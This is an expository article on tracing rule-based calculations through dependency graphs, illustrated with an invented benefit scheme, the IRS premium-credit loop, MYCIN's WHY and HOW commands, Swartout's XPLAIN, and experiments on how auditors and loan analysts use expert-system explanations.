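# Explaining rule-based calculations: how a computed figure is traced through its dependency graph

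## How a calculated result depends on its inputs and rules

A rule-based calculation follows formulas and conditions that people wrote down in advance. Income tax works this way, as do most welfare payments, payroll deductions and nearly all spreadsheet calculations. Software does the arithmetic, and the recipient usually sees only the final figure, such as a refund, an award or an amount owed. Because each step is explicit, a person with access to the rules and the facts can trace that figure back to what produced it. Statistical models are harder to explain this way because their parameters are fitted to data, and nobody wrote down a reason for each one. People often explain such models with techniques like Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its inputs.

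A small invented benefit shows how to work back from a calculated result. The inputs are four facts about a household: monthly wages of 1,800, other income of 200, two children and a rent of 700. The scheme has four parameters, which are the same for every household: a basic threshold of 1,000, an addition of 250 per child, a rent cap of 600 and a withdrawal rate of 0.4. Six rules turn the inputs and parameters into derived values. In the rules, "max" means the larger of two numbers and "min" means the smaller.

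| Derived value | Rule | This household |
|---|---|---|
| Income | wages + other income | 1,800 + 200 = 2,000 |
| Threshold | 1,000 + 250 × children | 1,000 + 500 = 1,500 |
| Excess | max(0, income − threshold) | 2,000 − 1,500 = 500 |
| Maximum award | min(rent, 600) | min(700, 600) = 600 |
| Reduction | 0.4 × excess | 0.4 × 500 = 200 |
| Award | max(0, maximum award − reduction) | 600 − 200 = 400 |

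### The dependency graph

A dependency graph is a diagram with one node per value and an arrow from each value to every value computed directly from it. In the graph for the benefit, wages and other income point to income. The number of children, the basic threshold and the addition per child point to the threshold. Income and the threshold point to the excess, and the excess and the withdrawal rate point to the reduction. On a separate branch, rent and the rent cap point to the maximum award. The two branches meet where the maximum award and the reduction point to the award. The graph has 14 nodes and 13 arrows, and it shows some facts about the scheme without any arithmetic. For example, no path leads from wages to the maximum award, so a pay rise cannot change that maximum.

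*Explanation Generation in Business Performance Models*, a 2007 paper by Daniels and Caron on diagnosing company accounts, defines these dependencies formally. A model is a set of equations of the form y = f(x₁, …, xₙ), and the graph's arrows run from each variable on the right-hand side of an equation to the variable on the left. The arrows point from cause to effect, and an explanation follows them backwards, from the whole to its parts.

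Software also uses the graph in the forward direction, to determine what to compute and when. According to Microsoft's *Excel Recalculation*, Excel first builds a tree of which cells depend on which, then a chain that puts the formulas in a workable order, and then calculates. When a user changes a cell, Excel marks everything downstream of it as "dirty" and recomputes those cells. If the household's wages change, income, excess, reduction and award must be recomputed, but the threshold and the maximum award do not need recalculating. Tracking dependencies also helps a person who checks figures by hand. *From Events to Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of a financial ratio, the average time customers take to pay, and notes that a correction to the revenue figure would require rechecking the ratio but not the average of unpaid invoices used to calculate it.

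### Tracing a value backward

Given the graph, the rules and the values for one case, the procedure for explaining a figure is short:

1. Take the value in question and find the rule that produced it.
2. Show that rule together with the values it used in this case.
3. If the person wants to know more about one of those values, and it is a derived value, go back to step 1 with that value.
4. If it is an input or a parameter, show where it came from (the application form, the scheme's table of rates) and stop on that branch.

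In step 2, the explanation is that the household's award is 400 because the maximum award is 600 and the reduction is 200. Someone who asks about the reduction learns that it is 0.4 times an excess of 500. The excess is income of 2,000 minus a threshold of 1,500. The income is wages of 1,800 plus 200, where that branch ends, four arrows from the award.

*Tax Knowledge Graph for a Smarter and More Personalized TurboTax* (Yu, McCluskey and Mukherjee, 2020) describes how TurboTax, the American tax preparation program, explains a line on a tax form. The program finds the calculation that produced the line, a subtraction in the paper's example, and puts it into words along with the two lines that went into it. It goes a level deeper when the user asks. Going deeper only on request matters more as the system grows. An explanation of the benefit could show all six of its rules at once, but the TurboTax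 graph has tens of thousands of calculation statements.

Step 2 needs the intermediate values, so the program must either have stored them or be able to recompute them. Storing them is safer. Suppose the scheme raises the basic threshold from 1,000 to 1,050 in April, and in May the household asks about its March award. A program that reruns the current rules will get a threshold of 1,550, an excess of 450, a reduction of 180 and an award of 420, and will then explain a figure that the household never received. Recomputing is sound only with the old inputs, parameters and code. Even that can fail in a spreadsheet, because some Excel functions, such as TODAY, return different values at different times.

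Stored values can also mislead if the record leaves out how each one arose. OpenFisca is an open-source engine for calculating taxes and benefits. Its documentation, in *Variables and formulas*, explains that a user may supply any variable as an input, including one that has a formula, and that the formula then does not run. When the engine cannot calculate a variable, it returns a default value. Backward tracing will stop at either kind of value as if it were a fact about the case, so a trace should label defaults. Otherwise, a reader cannot tell whether a zero for "other income" means that the household declared none or that nobody asked.

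### Why cycles cause trouble

The procedure ends only if no value depends on itself. Suppose the benefit counted the award as part of income. Tracing the award would then lead to the reduction, the excess, the income and back to the award. The forward calculation could not proceed either, since no value on the loop could be calculated first. Daniels and Caron therefore allow only models without cycles. Excel warns the user about a circular reference. An earlier version of OpenFisca keeps a list of the variables being calculated and raises an error if one comes up again for the same period.

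Legislators sometimes write circular rules anyway. In the United States, self-employed people can deduct health insurance premiums from their income, and people who buy insurance on the public marketplaces can get a tax credit whose size depends on their income. The deduction covers only premiums that the credit does not pay. So the deduction depends on the credit, the credit on income, and income on the deduction. The tax authority, the IRS (2014), published a method for resolving this, in which taxpayers guess the deduction, compute the credit, correct the deduction, and repeat until both change by less than a dollar.

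One of its examples is a family with premiums of $14,000 and an income of $82,425 before the deduction. Deducting the full $14,000 gives a credit of $7,678, which leaves a deduction of only $6,322. That smaller deduction raises the family's income and lowers the credit to $6,770. The figures settle at a deduction of $7,151 and a credit of $6,849, which add up to $14,000. Algebra gives the same answer. At this income the family must pay 9.5 percent of its income toward premiums, so the deduction d satisfies d = 0.095 × (82,425 − d).

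The IRS also lets the family stop early, with the deduction of $6,322 and the credit of $6,770, which leaves $908 of premiums neither deducted nor credited. Because the same facts and law permit two results, a trace has to include the method as well as the numbers. The IRS's *Publication 974* for the 2025 tax year still offers both methods, and it tells taxpayers whose figures never settle to use the shorter one or any other that satisfies the rules. An iterated result can be traced by treating each pass as a separate set of nodes, so that the deduction in pass three depends on the credit in pass two. This removes the loop but makes the trace long and repetitive, so the single equation is probably the better explanation for most readers.

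### What could matter and what matters here

The benefit's graph is the same for every household and includes every value that could affect anyone's award, but fewer of them affect the award in any one case. If our household's rent rises from 700 to 720, the award stays at 400 because the rent cap limits the maximum award to 600. Below the cap, each unit of rent counts, and a rent of 550 would reduce the award to 350. In a household with two children and an income of 1,400, a change in wages has no effect unless it takes income above 1,500, because the excess is zero up to that point.

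This is why the general graph alone is a poor explanation of a particular result. *Explainable Queries over Event Logs* (2020), which traces the results of queries on data streams, likewise finds that knowing its processing graphs is too coarse, and that an explanation has to depend on the chosen output and the actual input. Some calculation engines use this difference between the general graph and a particular calculation to avoid unnecessary work. According to *Recalculation algorithm*, the documentation of GRID's spreadsheet engine, a change is guaranteed to stop spreading wherever an intermediate value comes out the same as before. With the rent at 720, such an engine would recompute the maximum award, get 600 again and not recalculate the award.

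We think the explanation should still include the rent, even though a small change in rent would not change the award. *Provenance as Dependency Analysis* (Cheney, Ahmed and Acar, 2007) counts an output as dependent on an input if changing the input may change the output. The award depends on the rent in this sense, because a large enough cut in rent would change it. *Data Provenance as Automatic Differentiation* (Atkey and Perera, 2025) distinguishes a result being insensitive to an input in a given run from the input being unnecessary. For example, the square of a number does not respond to tiny changes around zero, but the number is still needed to compute it. Likewise, the award of 400 cannot be calculated without knowing that the rent was at least 600. A useful line in the trace is "maximum award 600, because the rent of 700 is above the cap", which mentions the rent and makes clear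 that it is not setting the figure.

Automatic methods tend to list too many inputs. In an example from Atkey and Perera, a customer buys three units at a price of 2 and returns three, so the total is zero at any price. Their yes-or-no dependency analysis still lists the price, because it records that both multiplications used the price but cannot record that their results cancel.

Programmers met the same problem when debugging. Weiser (1984), in *Program Slicing*, defined a slice as what remains of a program after deleting statements that do not affect chosen variables at a chosen point. An earlier study had found that experienced programmers did this in their heads while debugging. Slicing the benefit calculation for the maximum award keeps one of its six rules. Weiser also proved that no algorithm can find the smallest slice of every program, so practical tools produce slices that may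 include unnecessary statements. His slices had to hold for all inputs, but Korel and Laski (1988), in *Dynamic Program Slicing*, narrowed the slice to a single run. They ran a 15-instruction sorting program on the list 2, 4, which is already in order, and asked what determined the second number in the output. The slice contained two instructions, one that read the list and one that printed it.

### The questions people ask

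"Explain this figure" can mean several things. *Questioning the AI* (2020) presented a bank of questions that users ask AI systems, and *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) lists the bank's nine categories: input, output, performance, how, why, why not, what if, "how to be that" and "how to still be this". The questions were meant for machine-learning models, and a somewhat different list suits a calculation with written rules.

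| Question | From the household | What an answer takes |
|---|---|---|
| How did the program get this? | "Where does 400 come from?" | The graph with this case's values |
| Why does it ask for this? | "Why do you need my rent?" | The graph alone, followed forward |
| Why not another figure? | "Why not 600?" | The graph with values, and the case behind the other figure |
| What changed? | "Last month it was 440." | Stored values for both months |
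| What if? | "What if I earn 100 more?" | The rules, run again |
| Is the rule right? | "Why is the cap 600?" | Sources outside the calculation |

Tracing backward through the graph shows how a figure was calculated. Following the arrows forward shows why a question is asked. Rent, for example, is used to calculate the maximum award, which is used to calculate the award. MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, had a HOW command for the first purpose and a WHY command for the second. The graph shows what a question is used for in general, but the answer may not be needed in a given case. With two children and an income of 3,000 or more, the reduction is at least 600, so the award is zero whatever the rent.

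A "why not" question calls for a contrastive explanation, but the graph does not contain the alternative the person has in mind. The right explanation of a result of 400 therefore depends on what the person expected. Someone who expected 600 because that is the maximum needs to hear about the reduction of 200. Someone who expected 500 because a neighbor with the same income gets that amount needs a comparison with the neighbor, who has a third child, a threshold of 1,750 and a reduction of 100.

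Answering "What changed?" takes the same kind of comparison, with the household's own past as the reference case. If wages were 1,700 last month, the excess was 400, the reduction 160 and the award 440. Comparing these values with this month's traces the change in the award back to the wages. When several inputs have changed at once, one also needs to measure the influence of each, meaning how much the result changes when that input changes and the others stay the same.

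For "what if" questions, the arrows show which values could change, but the rules are needed to work out by how much. With 100 more in wages, the reduction is 240 and the award is 360. The two "how to" categories in the question bank cover the reverse problem of finding inputs that produce a given award. To reach an award of 500, the household would need 250 less income or one more child, and no change in rent would be enough. To keep its award of 400, it can pay any rent of 600 or more. Finding these answers requires a search over possible inputs, which a trace does not provide, though the search is easy for rules this simple.

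Tracing a figure through the graph does not show whether the rules are right. The rent cap of 600 has no arrow coming into it, so a trace stops there. The reason for the number, or its justification, may be a statute, a budget decision or a programmer's mistake. A program can cite it only if someone has attached it to the rule. The graph also cannot show whether the wages really were 1,800, which has to be checked with a payslip or a call to the employer.

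## MYCIN: answering "why" and "how" from a record of the rules used

MYCIN was a program that advised physicians on treating infections such as meningitis. Researchers at Stanford University built it in the 1970s as an expert system, a program that stores specialists' knowledge as written rules and applies them to a case. A physician answered its questions about the patient and the laboratory cultures, and MYCIN listed the suspected organisms and recommended drugs. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* describes an original version with 200 rules, and by 1978 there were almost 500.

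The explanation facility began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the team's own account, Shortliffe added a command that printed the rule behind the current question as code in LISP, MYCIN's programming language. The team saw that an English version would help physicians. Randall Davis then turned the command into WHY and added a second one, HOW. Almost ten years later, the team surveyed 200 physicians, who rated good explanations as the most important requirement for such a program.

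### Rules the program could translate

Under Rule 009, if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and a coccus (round), there is "strongly suggestive evidence" of strength 0.8 that it is Neisseria. Inside the program, the rule uses three building blocks: one joins conditions, one checks whether an attribute has a given value, and one records a conclusion.

MYCIN's rules were built from a library of 60 such blocks. Each block had an English template with blanks, and the program translated a rule into English by filling them in. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) points out that this saves work as the system grows, because a new rule made from existing blocks needs no new explanatory text. The templates also let the program search its own rules. To find the rules that could conclude Neisseria, it looked for that name in the slot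 for a rule's conclusion. For each attribute, it kept a list of the rules that used it and a list of the rules that could determine it. In a dependency graph, these two lists correspond to the arrows leaving and entering a value.

MYCIN worked backward from a goal. To identify an organism, it tried every rule that could conclude something about the organism's identity. If a rule's condition involved an attribute that MYCIN had not yet tried to find, finding it became a new goal, and MYCIN used other rules or asked the physician.

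### WHY and HOW

As it worked, MYCIN built a record called the history tree. Each node held a goal and showed how the program had pursued it, by asking a question or by trying rules. For each rule, the node recorded whether it had succeeded and, if not, why. When a rule's condition raised a new goal, MYCIN added that goal to the tree below the rule.

Scott and colleagues reproduce a consultation in which question 15 is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY, and MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It also reports that the organism is already known to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). If the infection did not begin in hospital, Rule 037 will add evidence of 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes E. coli, and weak evidence,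 0.1, that it is instead Pseudomonas aeruginosa.

Typing WHY again moves one level up the tree. MYCIN is trying to find the organism's category so that it can use Rule 003 to find its identity. Because the sample came from a normally sterile source, the rule gives evidence of 0.9 for any member of the category that matches the organism on two further properties, including whether it grows with or without oxygen.

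The HOW command traces a conclusion down the tree. MYCIN numbered each line of its answers, and line 1.3 was the conclusion that the organism is facultative. When the physician types HOW 1.3, MYCIN shows that Rule 027 gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. When the physician types HOW 1.1 to ask about the gram stain, the output is "You said so", with a reference to question 11. That branch ends at an input, just as tracing a benefit award backward ends at the wages on the application form.

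The published drawing of the history tree also mistakenly shows Rule 009 failing on its first condition, the gram stain. The organism in the dialogue is a gram-negative rod, so it meets that condition, and the rule should fail on the other, which requires a coccus.

Rule 037 changed over time. Shortliffe prints an earlier version that has no condition about hospitals and requires an aerobic organism. A stored trace that contained only the number 037 would therefore be ambiguous.

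### Adding up uncertain evidence

MYCIN gives each conclusion a certainty factor, a number from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true). When a rule succeeds, it contributes its own certainty factor multiplied by the certainty of its weakest condition. For example, a rule with a factor of 0.8 whose weakest condition has a certainty of 0.5 contributes 0.4. If two contributions X and Y both favor a conclusion, MYCIN combines them as X + Y(1 − X), so each new piece of evidence closes part of the remaining gap to 1.

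In one consultation, a physician asked how MYCIN had concluded that an organism was E. coli. The reply listed the physician's earlier answer, three rules and a running total. It did not include the contributions in the last column, but a reader can calculate them from the formula.

| Evidence | Running total | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's answer to question 9 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Rule 021 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
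| Rule 084 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Rule 003 | 0.74 | 0.42 |

For the last line, 0.55 + 0.42 × (1 − 0.55) gives 0.74. The running totals can be misleading about how much each rule contributes. Rule 003 appears to add only 0.19 because it came last, when the total was already 0.55. If it had come first, it would have added 0.42. The final figure is the same in any order.

MYCIN originally combined the evidence for and against a conclusion by subtracting the second from the first. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives the example of eight or nine supporting rules that together reach 0.999 and a single opposing rule of 0.8. Subtraction leaves 0.199, below the 0.2 threshold that many conditions had to reach, so one rule could cancel all the others. From about 1977 the program also divided the difference by 1 minus the smaller of the two strengths. In this example it divides 0.199 by 0.2, which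 gives about 0.99. Because the same facts and rules produce opposite conclusions under the two methods, the trace has to include the method used, as it does for the health insurance deduction.

The meaning of a certainty factor is also unclear. Some came from published statistics, but most combined the likelihood of a conclusion with the harm of missing it. Burn patients can get infections from several organisms, and a rule singled out Pseudomonas partly because it is often fatal and resists common antibiotics. A physician reading the trace sees one number and cannot separate the two considerations. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) showed that the original definition of the factors was inconsistent with the functions that combined them, although the trace still reported the arithmetic correctly.

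### Answering "why not?"

After a consultation, physicians could also type questions in ordinary English. MYCIN matched the questions against about 50 patterns and a dictionary of about 1,400 words, which was enough for such a narrow subject.

One physician asked why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus. To answer, the program found every rule that could have identified the organism as streptococcus, which was only Rule 033, and checked the history tree to see what had happened to that rule. One of the rule's conditions was that the organism be a coccus. MYCIN had already determined that this was false, so it had never tried the rule. The physician then asked why the organism was not a coccus, and MYCIN replied that it was definitely a rod, which excludes every other shape.

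Some answers involved a longer chain of rules. When a user asked whether MYCIN had found out about a blood count, it replied that only Rule 109 would have needed it. That rule helps decide whether an organism is a contaminant, which MYCIN had never needed to determine. Rule 159, one of the rules that could have required it, had failed because there was no evidence of a particular bacterium.

A failed condition explains why a rule did not apply, but meeting that condition may not be enough to make the rule apply. A benefit claimant who hears that she failed a residence test may also have failed an income test that the program never checked. A full answer to "why not?" would have to check the remaining conditions.

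MYCIN also handled circular rules, which also cause problems in tax software. In one case, finding an organism's identity led through three other rules to Rule 112, which required that identity. The program skipped Rule 112 and, when asked why, printed the whole loop.

### What Clancey found missing

William Clancey, who had worked on these explanations, discovered their limits through GUIDON, his program for tutoring medical students with MYCIN's rules. His *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* reports that the team was surprised by how little the explanation facility could do for a student.

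His main example is a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. MYCIN could display the rule and show that it applied, but it could not give the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. The program could choose drugs correctly without this information, so nobody had put it in. A physician who knows the reason can decide to break the rule when the infection might kill the child.

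Clancey found that physicians often could not explain rules they followed every day. Each reason can also be explained further. For example, an explanation about tetracycline soon leads to chemical bonding. He concluded that an explanation satisfies people when it connects to something they already understand. To test this, he wrote a program that restated the conditions in MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in a general account of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the rule about alcoholism, the program explained that alcoholics are more likely to draw organisms from the mouth into the lungs and are less able to resist infection.

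The rules also left out the plan behind the questions. Rule 535 concerns alcoholism and Rule 543 concerns steroids, and both help identify the bacteria behind a case of meningitis. MYCIN tried such rules in numerical order, so it asked about alcoholism first only because someone had entered that rule first. The order of conditions within a rule did have a purpose. MYCIN checked for meningitis before asking whether it was bacterial, which narrowed the problem from general to specific, but the program did not include this plan explicitly.

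Some conditions in MYCIN's rules had nothing to do with medicine. Rule 535 required the patient to be over 17 only so that the program would not ask whether a child was an alcoholic. In a trace, that condition looked the same as the medical evidence beside it.

The missing reasons also made the system harder to maintain. Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, found that people who had not written the rules had difficulty modifying them. He later reorganized the rules into a new system, NEOMYCIN, and put its strategy in separate general rules such as "if there are unusual causes, then pursue them". The reorganization took many hours of consultation with the people who had written the original rules.

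### XPLAIN: keeping the reasons while writing the program

William Swartout at MIT ran into the same problem with the Digitalis Therapy Advisor. The program calculated doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in slightly larger amounts. In 1979 he asked medical students and fellows to run it and say their questions aloud. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981), he sorted the questions into three types: how the program had calculated a figure, why an action was reasonable, and what the program was asking them. The Advisor could answer only questions about its methods.

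Even those answers were awkward because they included the program's bookkeeping. For example, the Advisor reported that it had added myxedema, a thyroid condition, to its list of "reasons of reduction". Swartout compared the missing reasons to those behind a recipe. A cook can bake a good cake without knowing what the baking powder is for.

His solution was XPLAIN, a system that wrote the advisory program itself and recorded how it had done so. It started with two bodies of knowledge. A domain model held facts about causes, for example that low potassium makes the heart more prone to a dangerous rhythm and that too much digitalis does the same. A set of domain principles held general advice on what to do. XPLAIN then worked as follows:

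1. It took a broad goal, such as anticipating a drug's toxic effects.
2. It found a principle for that goal. The one for toxicity tells the program to look for any finding that can cause the same danger as the drug, and to reduce the dose if the patient has it.
3. It searched the domain model for matches and found low potassium and high calcium, among others.
4. It wrote a specific step for each match, such as "if potassium is low, reduce the dose of digitalis".
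5. It broke each step into smaller ones until only basic operations such as multiplication were left.

Because XPLAIN kept this whole structure, the finished program could justify its questions. When a physician asked why it had asked for the potassium level, it explained that low potassium and digitalis both raise the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm, and that it would therefore lower the dose.

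Requiring reasons also exposed an error. The old Advisor treated myxedema as a condition that makes the heart more sensitive to digitalis, and it cut the dose to 0.67 of its previous value. Its trace described this rule accurately, but the rule was wrong. While rebuilding the program, Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, found that myxedema did not fit the principle for such conditions. According to the medical literature, the disease slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys rather than increasing sensitivity to it.

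XPLAIN could not justify its numbers in the same way. In one of Swartout's examples, a patient's calcium is 13, above the threshold of 11, so the program multiplies a dose of 0.25 by 0.8 and gets 0.20. The causal model gives a reason to reduce the dose but not to reduce it by a fifth. Its links carry no numbers, and when a program needed numerical weights, XPLAIN prompted the developer for them. The old Advisor had used a threshold of 10 and a factor of 0.75 for the same purpose.

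The method also takes a lot of preparation because someone must write down the facts and principles before XPLAIN can produce anything. Swartout rebuilt only major portions of the Advisor. He doubted that a system could recover the reasons from a finished program, because it would need just as much knowledge and the code might fit several explanations.

### Trace, justification and strategy

This work led to a distinction between three kinds of explanation, which Darlington reviews for medical software in *Using Explanation Facilities in Healthcare Expert Systems*. Experimenters later tested all three on auditors.

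| Kind | Question it answers | Medical example | Example from the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | Which rules and values produced this? | Rule 027 concluded that the organism is facultative | The award is 600 − 200 = 400 |
| Justification | Why is the rule right, or why does it exist? | Tetracycline stains growing teeth | Why the rent cap is 600 |
| Strategy | Why take these steps in this order? | Consider common causes first | Why the form asks about income before rent |

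Strategy matters less for a benefit calculation than for a diagnosis, because the order of the steps does not change the award, only how many questions the applicant has to answer. A form that asks about income first can skip the rent question if the income is too high for any award.

### Do XPLAIN's methods work for statutes and conventions?

XPLAIN derived rules from principles and kept a record of the derivation. This approach mostly does not carry over to rules that come from statute or convention. No facts about rents and households imply a cap of exactly 600, and a legislature with the same aims could have chosen 550 or 650. Some lenders charge interest as if every month had 30 days because the parties to the loan agreed to count that way, and no causal model would produce that number.

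Such rules need a different kind of justification. Clancey noted that a rule that follows from a definition can usually be justified by pointing this out, whereas a causal rule needs much more. A statutory cap is closer to a definition, so citing the provision that sets it explains why the cap applies to a household, but not whether the cap is good policy.

Knowing the purpose of a legal rule also gives people less freedom than knowing the purpose of a medical one. A physician who knows why children are not normally given tetracycline may still prescribe it to a child in an emergency. A benefits officer who knows that the cap exists to limit spending generally cannot pay more when the saving seems pointless, unless the law allows discretion. XPLAIN's way of catching errors also needs adjusting, because a programmer has to implement a statute even if it fits its purpose badly. The useful check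 is whether the code matches the law's text.

Recording the derivation is as useful for statutes as for medicine. Programmers make many decisions when they turn a legal text into code, such as which payments count as income or when to round, and these decisions disappear from the finished program just as the medical reasons did. Programmers can record them by linking each step to the passage it implements, as in Catala, a programming language for tax and benefit law.

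The purpose of a rule can also be stored, but only as text that someone writes by hand. Swartout warned that this text can stop matching the code, because people can change one without the other. If the legislature raises the rent cap and nobody updates the text, the program will show the new figure with the reason for the old one.

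## Experiments with auditors who were given explanations

Clancey and Swartout argued that people need the reasons behind the rules as well as a trace. Ye and Johnson (1995) tested this in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* by asking 20 practicing auditors to evaluate the conclusions of a simulated expert system that performed diagnostic audit tasks. The system provided traces, justifications and explanations of strategy. Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their beliefs about the system's conclusions the most.

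Twenty people is a small sample for comparing three kinds of explanation, and an audit conclusion is harder to check than a benefit calculation. Ye and Johnson expect their findings to hold where decisions depend on judgment, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. A justification is especially useful to an auditor who cannot check a conclusion and has to decide whether the reasoning behind it is sound. Anyone with the rules and the facts can recompute a benefit award, so a trace may be more persuasive for benefit awards than it was in the audit experiment.

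A dissertation on the same subject, *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, also found that users' opinions of a system depended heavily on whether it gave justifications. Justifications even affected ratings of how easy the system was to use. A good impression of one feature seems to have raised users' ratings of the others, which is a reason not to treat favorable ratings as evidence that people understood the advice.

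### Three outcomes

An explanation can lead a user to accept advice without understanding it, or to understand it without noticing that it is wrong. A claimant who reads that an award is 600 − 200 = 400 may accept the figure without being able to work out what happens if the rent falls to 550. A caseworker who understands every step may miss that the wages entered are last year's. Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, warned that an explanation can make users happy with a conclusion without giving them what they would need to refute it. He proposed judging explanations by whether users can act on a conclusion or refute it.

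Ye and Johnson measured acceptance. So did most of the experiments that followed, although some used measures that look like accuracy.

### Novices and experts in insolvency

Insolvency practitioners have to judge whether a failing company can recover. In *A validated expert system for decision making in corporate recovery* (1999), Collier, Leech and Clark described INSOLVE, an expert system for such decisions, which they validated with 17 experts. In 2006 these three researchers, with Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton, published an experiment on how insolvency professionals use explanations. The participants were 64 partners and managers, treated as experts, and 82 less senior staff, treated as novices. They worked through a complex case with a fully functioning expert system, whereas most earlier studies had used simulations.

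The system offered explanations at two points. Feedforward explanations appeared while the user was entering information and described in general how the facts relate to each other. Feedback explanations came after the recommendation and gave the reasons for it. In *Can Knowledge-Based Systems Be Designed to Counteract Deskilling Effects?*, Arnold, Collier and colleagues (2018) write that novices preferred feedforward explanations and basic facts such as definitions, while experienced professionals preferred feedback explanations of why the system suggested a course of action and what information it had used.

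Users were more likely to follow the recommendation when explanations were available. Experts followed it more closely the more feedback explanations they read. However, participants chose how many to open, so part of this pattern could come from experts who were already inclined to agree and therefore kept reading.

Novices followed the system more closely, but *Insolvency & Intelligent Systems Research*, a University of Melbourne summary of about twenty years of this work, reports that the experiments did not support the expectation that novices could use such systems to perform like experts.

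### Financial analysis with FINALYZER

A second group of experiments, at the University of British Columbia, used a simulated system for analyzing a company's finances. *Knowledge-based Support in a Group Decision Making Context* (Nah and Benbasat, 2004) describes a version called FINALYZER. Its developers recorded six senior analysts with 12 to 23 years of experience thinking aloud as they assessed a company's loan application, and built the system's analyses and explanations from the recordings. Users could ask about a conclusion in the case or about a financial concept in general.

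| Explanation | About a conclusion | About a concept, such as a financial ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Why | Why the conclusion matters | Why the concept is useful |
| How | How the system reached it | What the concept means |
| Strategic | How it fits with other conclusions and the goal | How it relates to other concepts |

FINALYZER's Why explanation is close to a justification, unlike MYCIN's WHY command, though it deals more with the importance of a conclusion than with the truth of the rule behind it.

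For the 1993 thesis *An experimental investigation of the use of explanations provided by knowledge-based systems*, Dhaliwal observed 80 novices and experts using the system from which FINALYZER was adapted. The two groups opened a similar proportion of the explanations but chose different types. Overall, participants used feedback explanations more than feedforward ones, and Why and How explanations more than Strategic ones. Only greater use of feedback explanations went with more accurate judgments, and only greater use of feedforward explanations went with higher ratings of usefulness. User ratings would therefore have favored feedforward explanations, which were not linked to greater accuracy.

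In *An experimental study of the use and effects of hypertext-based explanations* (1995), Jiye Mao studied whether easier access to explanations would change what people asked for. In the experiment, 26 experienced professionals and 29 accounting students worked on a realistic financial analysis problem. Both versions of the system contained the same information, but one presented its explanations as ordinary text and the other linked them with hypertext, so that a user could click on a term and read about it.

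The hypertext group made more accurate decisions. Both novices and experts in that group also asked for more "deep" explanations, Mao's term for explanations of the underlying financial concepts. The group made about 37 percent of these requests while making a judgment, rather than while studying the concept by itself. How explanations made up 42 percent of the hypertext group's requests for deep explanations, against 28 percent of the other group's. Experts asked for a much higher share of How explanations than novices did, and for fewer Why and Strategic ones.

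Mao also had participants think aloud, which gives better evidence about understanding than a questionnaire does. People had trouble following the recommendations when they lacked background knowledge and had no easy way to get it, especially when a concept was unfamiliar. Readers of calculation traces can have the same problem, since a line such as "excess = income − threshold" does not help someone who does not know what the scheme counts as income.

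### When experts disagree with the system

Nah and Benbasat had groups of three use FINALYZER to assess a company's loan application. The participants were 27 novices, all business students with training in accounting, and 18 experts, who regularly made commercial loan decisions and had an average of 13 years of relevant experience. Each person first studied the application alone and rated six aspects of the company, such as its liquidity and the quality of its management, from 1 to 10. Each group then agreed on ratings with the help of the system.

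Nah and Benbasat scored each group by adding up the differences between its ratings and those of the six analysts behind FINALYZER. If the analysts rated liquidity at 4 and the group rated it at 6, that question added 2 points. Novice groups ended up an average of 4.9 points from the analysts and expert groups 6.8, a difference that just reached statistical significance with 15 groups. Before using the system, novices and experts had been about equally far from the analysts. Novices then moved 4.3 points closer and experts 1.7. Novices also rated the system as more useful than experts did.

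Every group had both the system's analyses and its explanations, so this experiment cannot separate their effects. Nah and Benbasat report finding in an earlier study that the explanations were mainly responsible for shifts in group judgments.

Nah and Benbasat attribute the experts' resistance partly to personal investment in their own opinions, which can make people defensive, but one example in the paper suggests another reason. FINALYZER concluded that the company had accepted lower asset turnover (sales relative to assets) in return for a higher profit margin. One expert agreed that turnover was low but called it "a dangerous conclusion" that this explained the higher margin. A better computer could have raised the margin, and the low turnover could simply be bad management.

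The expert accepted the figures but disputed the causal claim, and a trace showing how the system calculated both ratios would not have settled that dispute. The objection may have been right, but the scoring could not credit it because it treated the judgments of the system's own analysts as correct. In such an experiment, a user who catches a real mistake scores worse than one who accepts it.

### Why people often leave explanations unopened

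Gregor and Benbasat reviewed the existing studies in *Explanations from intelligent systems* (1999) and concluded that explanations matter to users in three situations: when something looks anomalous, when they want to learn, and when they need a particular piece of knowledge to take part in solving the problem. Even then, users will not open an explanation if it takes "too much" effort.

The dissertation on variations in explanation compared explanations that appeared automatically with ones that users had to request, and concluded that having to press even one key may affect whether someone views an explanation. A user who never opens a justification may also conclude that the system has none.

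Gregor and Benbasat recommend showing explanations automatically if this is not too intrusive, and otherwise providing them through hypertext links. They also recommend explanations specific to the case, so a benefit program should mention the household's own rent instead of showing a general paragraph about rent caps. Because reading takes effort, automatic display works best for short explanations, with further levels of explanation available on request, as in TurboTax.

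Gregor and Benbasat's advice on content draws on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of argument, in which a warrant connects data to a claim and backing supports the warrant. In the benefit example, the claim is that the maximum award is 600, the data is a rent of 700, the warrant is the rule that caps rent at 600, and the backing is the law that sets the cap. A trace supplies the data and the warrant. Gregor and Benbasat expect explanations that also provide adequate justification to be more persuasive and to increase trust, consistent with Ye and Johnson's findings.

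*Explanations from knowledge-based systems and cooperative problem solving* (2001) found that users used explanations more often when a problem required them to cooperate with the system. Those who used explanations more often also solved problems better.

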